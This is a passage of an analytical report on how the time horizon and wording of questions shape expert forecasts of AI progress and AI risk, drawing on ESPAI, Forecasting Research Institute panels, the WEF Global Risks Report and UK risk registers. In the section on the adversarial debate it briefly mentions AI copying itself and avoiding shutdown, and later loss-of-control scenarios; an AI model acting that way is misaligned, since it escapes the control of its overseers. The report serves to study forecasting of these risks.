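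Advances in language models may explain this, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. But when they resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, those in the fixed-probabilities framing, who had no list of years to influence them, gave later forecasts for the milestones than they had three years before. The group was small, and the 2019 question was stricter, requiring AI to have reached the milestone publicly and not just be capable of it. Still, some of the apparent optimism in 2019 could have come from the shorter list of years.

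Misreading the question could contribute too. Some respondents seem to have thought their three probabilities should add up to 100%, as if each covered a separate period. People who make this mistake give too low a probability for the later dates, because their answers for those dates leave out the chance that the event happened earlier. Grace and colleagues removed such answers only from people who had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. Someone who wrote 20%, 30% and 50% every time would have stayed in the data, and nobody can tell from those answers whether they were a mistake or a real forecast.

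The answer scales also differ in that a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a number of years has no upper limit. More importantly, respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing must say when the chance will reach 90%, which suggests that it will. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can easily write 20% for all three periods in the fixed-years framing, but in the fixed-probabilities framing has to write something like "never". ESPAI accepted that answer and counted it as 100 million years. Dreksler and colleagues did not allow it, and they warn that this may have made their fixed-probabilities forecasts too early. But such doubts cannot be the whole explanation. In the fixed-years group, the median chance of automating retail sales by 2073 was 90%, so most people had few doubts that it would happen, and the framing effect was still large.

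Rounding is probably less important. Nearly all the medians are round numbers, and for remote events it matters whether someone writes 0%, 1% or 5%. But rounding to the nearest ten can't turn 50% into 30%, or 20 years into 40.

Construal-level theory explains little here. An effect as small as the one in the 2026 replication is probably too small to double a forecast, even if reading "40 years" makes HLMI feel remote and reading "90%" makes it feel close.

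### Which framing is more accurate

If one framing reliably gave better forecasts, survey designers could use it instead of averaging the two. Grace and colleagues explain that when the 2016 survey began, other surveys of AI timelines had recently used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting used fixed years. The difference between older surveys may therefore come partly from their wording.

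Zhang and colleagues were the first to try to score the forecasts. The 2016 respondents' answers implied that AI would reach about four of the survey's milestones by January 2022 (3.92, 95% interval 1 to 7), but it had reached two. The 2019 respondents' answers implied 1.65 milestones, and AI had reached one. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Results for individual milestones were mixed. The 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of beating professional testers on all Atari games by late 2033, and a system did so in March 2020. They expected AI to beat top poker players by mid-2021, and it did in July 2019. But they also gave AI an even chance of beating the best Angry Birds players by 2020, and it had not done so by 2022.

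Zhang and colleagues did not score the two framings separately, so their count does not show which was more accurate. It also ends in January 2022, when the forecasts looked slightly too early, if anything, which would have favored the fixed-years framing. Since then, AI has advanced so quickly that many of the forecasts now look much too late. The 2016 respondents thought AI was 43 years away from a 50% chance of routinely proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, but AI systems were already proving major theorems in 2026. On milestones like this one, the framing with the earlier dates will be more accurate.

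That would not prove that asking with fixed probabilities is better. A single surprise, the success of large language models, brought many of the milestones forward together, so they are far from independent tests. If progress had stalled, the fixed-years framing would have looked better, equally by accident. A fairer comparison would also check calibration within each framing, for example whether AI had reached about 30% of the milestones that people gave a 30% chance.

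Researchers can now begin to compare the forecasts from each framing with what happened. The 10-year forecasts from the 2016 survey reached their target date in mid-2026, and both framings covered the same 32 milestones. The samples are small, with only 24 respondents split between the two framings for some milestones. Researchers would also have to decide when a task became "feasible", which the survey defined as something a leading lab could do within a year if it chose to. This can be hard to determine, even afterwards, if no lab has tried to build the capability.

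## Forecasting panels at short and long horizons

ESPAI did not ask about extinction in the next few years, so it can't show how one person's estimate of that risk grows as the period gets longer. Forecasting panels can, because they ask the same people for probabilities at several dates. Researchers can also score the answers for near dates while the distant ones are still open. But seeing the dates together probably makes people more careful about time, as with ESPAI's questions about 2 and 30 years after HLMI.

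Most of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock. FRI has run a large tournament, a long debate between people who disagreed about AI risk, and a monthly panel.

### Extinction by 2030 and by 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk. The 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The questions ranged from AI test scores in the next few years to human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

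*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters also gave much lower estimates for 2030. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Superforecasters' median forecast | By 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 0.01% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.0001% | 0.38% |

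The superforecasters took account of the time period. Their extinction estimate for 2100 was 3,800 times their estimate for 2030, for a period only about ten times as long. If the yearly risk were constant, their 0.38% estimate for 2100 would imply about 0.04% by 2030, which is 400 times the estimate they gave. They must have expected nearly all the danger to come after 2030, which is coherent and reasonable for a technology that was still improving.

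It is less clear why the extinction forecast rose so much more steeply than the catastrophe forecast, which rose only 213-fold. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast implies that about one in 100 AI catastrophes by 2030 would end in extinction, compared with more than one in six by 2100. Superforecasters may have thought that systems able to kill everyone would take longer to develop than systems able to kill a tenth of humanity. They may also have had trouble with the scale, since few people have a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in a hundred thousand.

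The spread of the answers suggests that the scale did matter. The highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty for 2100. Their answers were proportionally further apart for 2050, and further still for 2030. One in a thousand is 1,000 times one in a million, but the two differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. This may explain why the ratios were larger for nearer dates, even though the near future should be easier to predict.

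Superforecasters' answers also depended on when they expected advanced AI. They more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction by 2100 when they assumed that by 2070 there would be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, or AI that transforms the world economy. A fourfold increase gives about 1.5%, still only half of the experts' 3%. Different expectations about timing therefore seem to explain some, but not all, of the disagreement between the two groups.

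### A debate about the next thousand years

To find out why the two sides disagreed, FRI ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were skeptical of the risk and 11 who were concerned about it (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*). Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, but they were not a random sample of AI experts, because FRI found them through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community.

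Participants read, debated and revised their forecasts over eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was below $1 trillion a year.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. Outside events partly explain the concerned group's small shift. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three cited the greater attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4's release.

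The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds about 2100 and most of which would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. The two sides' disagreement about 2100 evidently had little to do with what they expected to see by 2030, so asking experts only about the next few years would have missed most of it.

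The groups came much closer when they considered the next thousand years:

| Outcome and period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Rosenberg and colleagues found some support for the view that skeptics and concerned participants agreed about the danger and disagreed only about when it would come. The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045.

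But the second row of the table also covers more outcomes. The severe harms included extinction, a 50% fall in the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. A world where most people are miserable would count as a severe harm in the 1,000-year question, but not as an existential catastrophe in the 2100 question. The longer horizon therefore can't explain the convergence by itself, because the outcome changed too.

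If the yearly risk stayed constant, the skeptics' 0.12% by 2100 would grow to only about 1.5% over a thousand years. To reach 30%, either the yearly risk must rise sharply after 2100 or most of the 30% must come from harms the narrower definition left out. Both seem plausible. The skeptics expected AI to take centuries to displace humans, and one of the main disagreements was whether killing every living person would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI. People who think it would remain difficult can still believe that AI might make life much worse.

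The concerned group put the risk at 20% by 2100. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would add up to about 94% over a thousand years. Their answer was 40%, so they expected the danger to be concentrated in this century. They seem to have thought that if humanity gets through the arrival of powerful AI, it will probably be much safer afterwards.

Even among people who worry about AI, probability estimates can depend on how broadly the outcome is defined. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in a comment on the results that his views were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, but that he considered extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. To separate the effect of the horizon from the effect of the definition, researchers would have to ask the same people about the broad set of harms by 2100 and about existential catastrophe over 1,000 years.

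The skeptics' date of 2450 is also hard to interpret. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people's thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. The median skeptic apparently expected humans to stay in charge for about 350 years after that. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need physical abilities and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. Others may have read the question differently. Greenblatt asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if humans deferred to AI advisers that served them well.

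### What "AGI by 2050" leaves out

FRI's largest continuing project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. Every month, 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy answer a new set of questions (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds, and panelists can win prizes for accuracy.

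In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panelists estimated the probability of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it arrives by then, when it will arrive. The question defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' median probability was 80%. If AGI arrives before 2100, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

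A reader could easily take this to mean that experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050. But the date applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives this century. To get the overall probability, the chance by each date has to be multiplied by 80%:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

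On this calculation, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058, seven or eight years after the date that would probably appear in a headline. Someone planning for 2039 might likewise prepare for a 25% chance even though the experts' answers imply about 20%.

Even these overall figures are approximate, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three experts give AGI a 20%, 80% and 90% chance of arriving this century and, assuming it does, a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying the medians gives 80% × 50%, or 40%. But the experts' own overall estimates for 2050 are 18%, 40% and 9%, with a median of 18%. FRI could avoid the problem by calculating each panelist's overall probability and then taking the median.

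The wording may also have made the dates earlier. LEAP's dates come from the fixed-probabilities framing, which usually produced earlier forecasts in ESPAI. However, LEAP panelists could use the first part of the question to express doubt about whether AGI would ever arrive, which was much more awkward to do under ESPAI's wording.

Another complication is that the question counted AGI as having arrived only once most panelists agreed that it existed, which could be some time after a suitable system appeared. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, critics objected to a similar feature of another LEAP question.

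### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its clearest result, reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, is that participants had underestimated AI. Three of the questions were about tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). A fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

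| AI result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants underestimated progress in some technologies and overestimated it in others. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and the median domain expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, when the true figure was 0.01 million. A general habit of expecting too little change by a given date would not produce errors in both directions.

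Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which favored these formulas. The median forecast of the whole group was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

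FRI had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. AI experts were less wrong about AI progress and also gave a higher chance of extinction, but the accuracy scores covered nuclear weapons, biology and climate technology as well. Accuracy on a question such as the price of hydrogen is weak evidence of good judgment about AI. Participants were also so similar in accuracy that any link to their views on risk would have been hard to detect.

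LEAP forecasts made much later had the same problem. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure of 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

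A reader pointed out, though, that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, solving one more can double a model's score. Still, the experts had predicted the equivalent of about two solved problems for the following year, and the first new leading model solved more than twice that many.

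In Wave 8, experts forecast METR's task-completion time horizon, measured here as the length of task that an AI should complete with 80% reliability. The best result when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the increase that experts had expected over eight months had appeared within three weeks. The survey stayed open for another three days, so some panelists may have seen the result before answering.

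News like this seems to affect longer-range forecasts too. In mid-2025 and again in wave 8, panelists rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where 7 was a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 was a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average expected rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both surveys asked about 2040, so the longer horizon can't explain the change. Most people's ratings changed only a little, but the superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs more than the experts on average.

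### The Millennium Prize forecast

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics. In mid-2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by the end of 2027. The median was 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%.

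AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems on September 8, 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents working for OpenAI showed that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down by producing infinitely fast motion. The agents built on a strategy that two mathematicians in Spain had developed.

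Then, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Yates (2026) quotes from his statement in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The proof is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two organizations that specialize in Lean endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

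The 60% forecast for 2040 was reasonable. Events with a 60% chance should happen more often than not, and this one did. The experts were much further off about timing. They gave something a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and it happened twice in the autumn of 2026.

However, the 2027 forecast will probably be correct under the question's rules, because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute reports it. Clay requires publication in a suitable outlet, then a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, as Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80%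 for 2040.

The answer could be "no" even for 2030. Clay took seven years after publication to recognize the solution to the only problem solved before 2026. At that pace, it would not recognize a proof published in 2026 until 2033. The Riemann proof also arrived as about 17 million lines of code without a paper to explain it, so the two-year wait may not have begun.

The dates in the question therefore refer to a prize committee's decision, not to the proof itself. Panelists who knew the rule should have given a probability near zero for 2027, as Mayland did. The median of 10% suggests that many didn't know the rule or ignored it, and forecast the proof instead. If so, their 10% underestimated AI, even though the official scoring will make it look too high.

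### Do the errors grow with the horizon?

Forecasters underestimated AI progress over periods from a few months to several years. The errors look larger for more distant dates. The experts' coding forecast for 2026 came true about a year early, and the one for 2030 about five years early. But a single mistake about speed would cause both errors. If AI progresses twice as fast as people expect, something they predict in two years will happen one year early, and something they predict in twenty will happen ten years early.

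To show that a long horizon adds its own error, researchers would have to find that forecasts for distant dates overestimate how long AI progress will take by a larger factor than forecasts for near dates do. Nobody seems to have done this. The long-range forecasts already known to be wrong would be a misleading sample, because they are bound to be ones that underestimated AI progress. A prediction that AI will do something by 2040 can turn out too cautious in any earlier year, but nobody can show that it was too bold until 2040.

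The tournament's AI questions are better evidence, because they had fixed dates and could have resolved either way. But there were only four, and all depended on the same advances in language models. The 2016 ESPAI forecasts, scored in January 2022, had erred slightly in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. Experts seem to have underestimated one exceptional period of progress, which does not establish a lasting bias about distant dates.

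None of these forecasts tests how well people judge the risk of catastrophe. People can underestimate AI's abilities without underestimating its danger by the same amount. The two sides in the 2023 debate disagreed enormously about the danger, though they gave almost the same probability of powerful AI by 2100. Mistakes about the speed of AI progress could still matter a lot for short horizons. A superforecaster who gave a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by 2030 was relying heavily on the assumption that dangerous systems would not exist by then.

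### The claim that AI is always a convenient distance away

People have long suspected AI forecasters of choosing dates that suit them. One version of this claim, which the writer Kevin Kelly named the Maes-Garreau law, is that forecasters place the major breakthrough just within their own lifetimes so that they can expect to benefit from it. Another is that forecasters always predict AI in about twenty years, close enough to be exciting but far enough away that few people will remember a failed prediction.

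Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested these ideas in 2012 with 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found no sign that people matched their predictions to their own life expectancy. But experts and non-experts both most often predicted dates 15 to 25 years ahead, which gives the second version some support.

More recent surveys fit this pattern less well. If AI were always the same distance away, the predicted date would move back by a year every year. In ESPAI, the 50% date for HLMI went from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 years away in 2023, a fall of 21 years, when a fixed date would have come only seven years closer. The 2023 figure does fall within the suspicious range, but two other forecasts are far outside it. The same respondents put the full automation of labor 93 years away, and the skeptics in FRI's debate expected AI to take more than 400 years to displace humans.

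Even so, people may forecast differently when nobody can check the result. The tournament's organizers found that the participants most convinced of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. The organizers suggest that people look more for evidence confirming their views when the danger of an embarrassing score is remote, much as Robin Hanson's argument about incentives predicts. But people who sincerely expect dangerous AI to arrive after 2030 would also give extreme answers only for the later dates. The organizers also found that these participants overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be, which is harder to explain by sincere expectations about timing.

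## How risk rankings change with the horizon asked about

Forecasting panels produce probabilities, but governments and companies often work from rankings, which order risks without giving their probabilities. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), harm from AI ranks 30th out of 33 risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk.

### How the survey works

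The World Economic Forum, which holds the annual Davos meeting, surveys people from its own network, whom it calls leaders and experts. For the 2026 report it used 1,302 responses from August and September 2025. About 38% of the respondents worked in business, 24% in academia, 13% in civil society, and 10% each in government and international organizations. The Forum recorded their areas of expertise but did not publish a breakdown, so the number of AI specialists is unknown. Since the risks range from inflation to infectious disease, most respondents probably specialize in something other than AI.

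In the main part of the survey, 1,105 people scored the "likely impact (severity)" of the risks from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten years. The Forum ranked the risks by their average scores. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which covers intended and unintended harm to people, businesses, ecosystems and economies, averaged 3.50 over two years and 5.28 over ten years. About 10% of respondents gave it a 6 or 7 for the two-year period, and about half did for the ten-year period.

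In a separate question, respondents picked the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came 8th, with 4% of the votes. The table shows how AI and some other risks ranked on each question. "Geoeconomic confrontation" means countries using tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against each other.

| Risk | Votes for top risk of 2026 | Severity over 2 years | Severity over 10 years |
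|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Cyber insecurity | 9th | 6th | 8th |
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1st | 1st | 19th |
| Biodiversity loss | 21st | 26th | 2nd |
| Pollution | 24th | 9th | 10th |

### Why AI came 8th for 2026

AI ranks 8th for one year, 30th for two years, and 5th for ten. If only the length of the period mattered, its ranks for one and two years should be close. It is hard to think of a belief about AI that would produce this pattern. The change in the type of question explains it much better.

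A vote count reflects only how many people put AI first, while an average includes everyone's score. Suppose four people in a hundred give AI the maximum score of 7 and the other 96 give it a 3. The average is 3.16, but four votes in a hundred were enough for 8th place in the actual vote. The real scores were somewhat similar, with about 4% of respondents giving AI a 7 over two years. Pollution shows the opposite pattern, since many people think it does serious damage but hardly anyone expects it to cause the next global crisis.

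AI's 8th place also depends on few votes. Its 4% amounts to about 52 people, and every risk from 18th place down got about 1% or less. If about 40 of those people had chosen a different risk, AI would have been in that lower group.

The Forum's survey of business leaders is further evidence that AI can rank high over a two-year horizon when people choose a few risks instead of scoring them all. More than 11,000 executives in 116 economies picked the five biggest threats to their own country, rather than to the world, over the next two years. AI made the top five in only 20 countries, but it came first in three of them.

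### Growing harm, overlapping categories or distance

The rise from 30th to 5th is more informative, because the same people used the same scale for both periods. A longer period raises nearly every score, so AI's higher score would mean little by itself. In the previous edition, all 33 risks scored higher over ten years than over two, according to *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon*, an article from the sustainable development institute IISD. But a tendency to rate every risk as worse over a longer period could not change their order, and neither could discounting, which treats equally distant harms alike, so something else must have raised AI's score more than most others.

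Respondents may simply expect AI to do more harm as it becomes more capable. The forecasters in the previous section also expected most of the danger to come later. When the Forum's respondents judged the outlook for technological risks as a whole, about 32% expected a calm or stable two years, but only 18% expected a calm or stable decade. Biodiversity loss climbs 24 places in the ranking, only one fewer than AI, and its severity score rises more than that of any other risk. Explaining why people expect the loss of species to matter more in ten years than in two does not require a psychological theory.

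The Forum suggests that AI may rank low over two years because respondents see its harms as distant, or because they count them under more current risks such as misinformation and war. These risks do overlap. Atkinson and Markovitz (2025) note in *3 surprising findings in this year's Global Risks Report* that respondents to the previous survey named AI as a leading influence on misinformation. A respondent who has already given misinformation a 6 may see little harm left to score under AI.

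However, misinformation and cyber insecurity also rank high on the ten-year list, so respondents could have put AI's harms into those categories for both periods. This overlap can help explain why AI ranks so low in the shorter term, but it can't explain the climb unless respondents also expected new harms that don't fit elsewhere, such as mass unemployment. The climb would then reflect their beliefs about what AI will do rather than an effect of the horizon.

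The feeling of distance could also have raised AI's score, but to improve AI's rank it would have needed to raise that score more than the scores of other risks. Small differences do matter in this ranking, since over ten years the risk in 19th place averaged 4.57, only 0.71 points below AI in 5th, or about 0.05 points per place. If distance had added half a point to AI alone, AI would have ranked about 15th without it, which would still be a large climb from 30th.

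Distance in time had a far smaller effect on abstract thinking in the 2026 replication (d = 0.08). If an effect of that size carried over in full to severity scores, which nobody has shown, it would add about 0.13 points, enough to move a risk up two or three places in the ranking. Most of the rise is therefore most likely because experts genuinely expect the harm to grow.

The survey's design could have exaggerated the change in rankings between the two horizons. People who score the same risk over two years and ten may feel they should give different answers. They may also sort risks into "now", such as trade wars, and "later", such as AI, and score them accordingly. The Forum could test this by asking each respondent about only one of the two periods, chosen at random.

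### Did respondents judge a decade or a date?

Geoeconomic confrontation ranked first over two years, and it was the only risk to get a lower severity score over ten. Yet a trade war can't do less total damage over ten years than over two, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

This apparent contradiction probably arose because respondents pictured the world in about 2036 instead of adding up the damage between now and then. The question asked about impact "over a 2-year and 10-year period", which is loose enough to allow that reading.

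The difference matters for anyone who uses the ten-year list to set priorities. If respondents pictured 2036, AI's 5th place is weak evidence of how much harm it might do in, say, 2029. A harm that peaks after four years and then fades could score low on both lists.

### Three years of nearly the same rank

AI's rank has barely changed between editions. Over two years, it ranked 29th in the 2024 edition and 31st in 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2025* (2025), and 30th in 2026. Over ten years, it ranked 6th in 2025 and 5th in 2026. AI systems improved greatly during this time, so respondents may always place the danger at a comfortable distance in the future.

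The ranks are weak evidence for that, partly because only two years separate the 2024 and 2026 editions. A harm that people expected in the early 2030s would have fallen outside the two-year period in both. AI's rank also depends on how people rate the other 32 risks. In the 2026 edition, worries about tariffs and the economy rose sharply, which could have kept AI's rank down even if concern about AI had grown.

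Atkinson and Markovitz, who work for the Forum, ask whether people underestimate how soon AI could do harm. That is plausible, since the forecasting panels underestimated how fast AI would improve. But the ranking can't confirm it or rule it out, because the Forum never specified what would have to happen for a risk to deserve a 3 or a 6. So although the two-year period in the 2025 edition is nearly over, nobody can check whether 31st place was right.

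### How the UK government chooses a horizon

How far ahead a government looks when it ranks risks can determine whether AI appears on the list. The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. For each risk, officials describe a plausible worst case and estimate the chance that it will happen at least once within a set period. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the period is five years for accidents, severe weather and other non-malicious risks, and two years for malicious ones.

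These different periods make the percentages hard to compare. Suppose that an attack on a power grid and an accidental failure each have a 1% chance of happening in any year. The attack would be given a probability of 2.0% over two years, and the accident 4.9% over five. The accident would look about two and a half times as likely, though the yearly risk is the same. This could easily happen with AI, since the same system might cause the same damage through a fault or through misuse.

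A House of Lords committee and the Royal Academy of Engineering have both criticized the assessment for covering too short a period. In a hypothetical example, a technology carries a catastrophic risk of 0.1% a year for five years and 5% a year for the next fifteen. The probability of catastrophe is only 0.5% over the first five years but about 54% over all twenty. A government that looked only five years ahead would consider the risk minor, even if it needed ten years to prepare for it.

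Short periods better suit the register's main purpose, helping people prepare for emergencies. The yearly chance of a severe storm or a major fire changes slowly, so the risk over one five-year period is a fair guide to the risk over the next. Officials can also describe such events in enough detail to plan for them. Short periods become a problem when readers treat the register as a list of everything that could go badly wrong.

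In July 2025 the UK Government added a separate assessment, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, for risks that develop slowly. It covers 26 of them, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". Cyber threats and disinformation have their own entries, so the categories overlap much as they do in the Forum's survey.

The analysis gives no probabilities, on the grounds that they work less well for long-lasting problems that affect whole systems. Instead it describes possible futures and suggests that organizations work through the consequences of a scenario from one year to twenty or more years ahead. Nobody has to give a doubtful estimate for the 2040s. But without probabilities or a ranking, officials can't use the analysis to judge whether AI deserves more money than antimicrobial resistance or the pandemic listed in the main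 register.

The most extreme AI scenarios are in a separate document. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Jarvis (2026) replied that the 2025 register mentions AI as a chronic risk and that the science and technology department keeps its own AI risk register, which does include loss of control. The new edition of the national register, published in July 2026, added cyberattacks on digital infrastructure, water systems and the police (Infosecurity Magazine, *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*). Attackers could use AI for any of these, but the harm would count as a cyber risk.

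Calling AI a chronic risk suggests that it will develop slowly, but another part of the same government has been planning for the possibility that it will develop quickly. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They range from slow progress to a take-off that brings rapid economic growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). A minister could reasonably treat AI as a long-term trend after reading the chronic risks analysis and as urgent after reading the scenarios.

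### Which AI risks experts put first

The Forum's survey treats all harm from AI as one risk, so it can't show whether the horizon changes which AI harms people worry about. Surveys about AI separate the harms, but each tends to use a single horizon.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts to look ahead to 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that the experts' main concerns included disruption of the labor market, the weakening of democracy, and AI companies gaining power over the governments that are supposed to regulate them. AI researchers who were asked about the next thirty years in the ESPAI survey were most often concerned about false information.

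This difference can't be attributed to the horizon, because foreign policy experts work on institutions professionally and the two surveys offered different choices. The ESPAI result is still useful on its own. It shows that researchers asked about the next thirty years were most concerned about false information, a harm that was already happening and familiar when they answered. But without a group that answered the same questions about the next two years, we can't tell whether the horizon changed the ranking.

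### An experiment with three dates

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly varied the date in a prediction about AI, though their March 2024 survey was of 2,440 American adults from the general public, not experts. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The predicted date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no prediction. Everyone then answered questions about when jobs would be automated, how much they worried about losing work, and whether they supported policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

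A nearer date generally did not make people more worried about their jobs or more supportive of any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a prediction, they found that these people were slightly more concerned than the control group about unemployment caused by technology, but their views on policy were no different.

UC Merced's own news article, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), gives a confusing account of this. It first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later says that only 2060, the most distant date, significantly raised worry about job loss. The later statement fits the published abstract better, but it doesn't show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did. One group can differ significantly from the control group while another falls just short, even if the two barely differ from each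 other.

The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. In March 2024, the 2026 group read that AI could replace teachers and nurses in about two years, and many may have dismissed it. The predictions did little to change participants' own estimates of when jobs would disappear. If people did not accept the date, the experiment can't show how they would react to a danger they believed was close.

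If near dates automatically alarmed people in general, the effect should have appeared in a sample of more than two thousand ordinary adults. Its absence makes a strong reflex of this kind less likely in experts too. But AI researchers have their own views about when powerful systems will arrive, so a short text with a date in it would probably move them even less, however worried they are about dangers they consider close.

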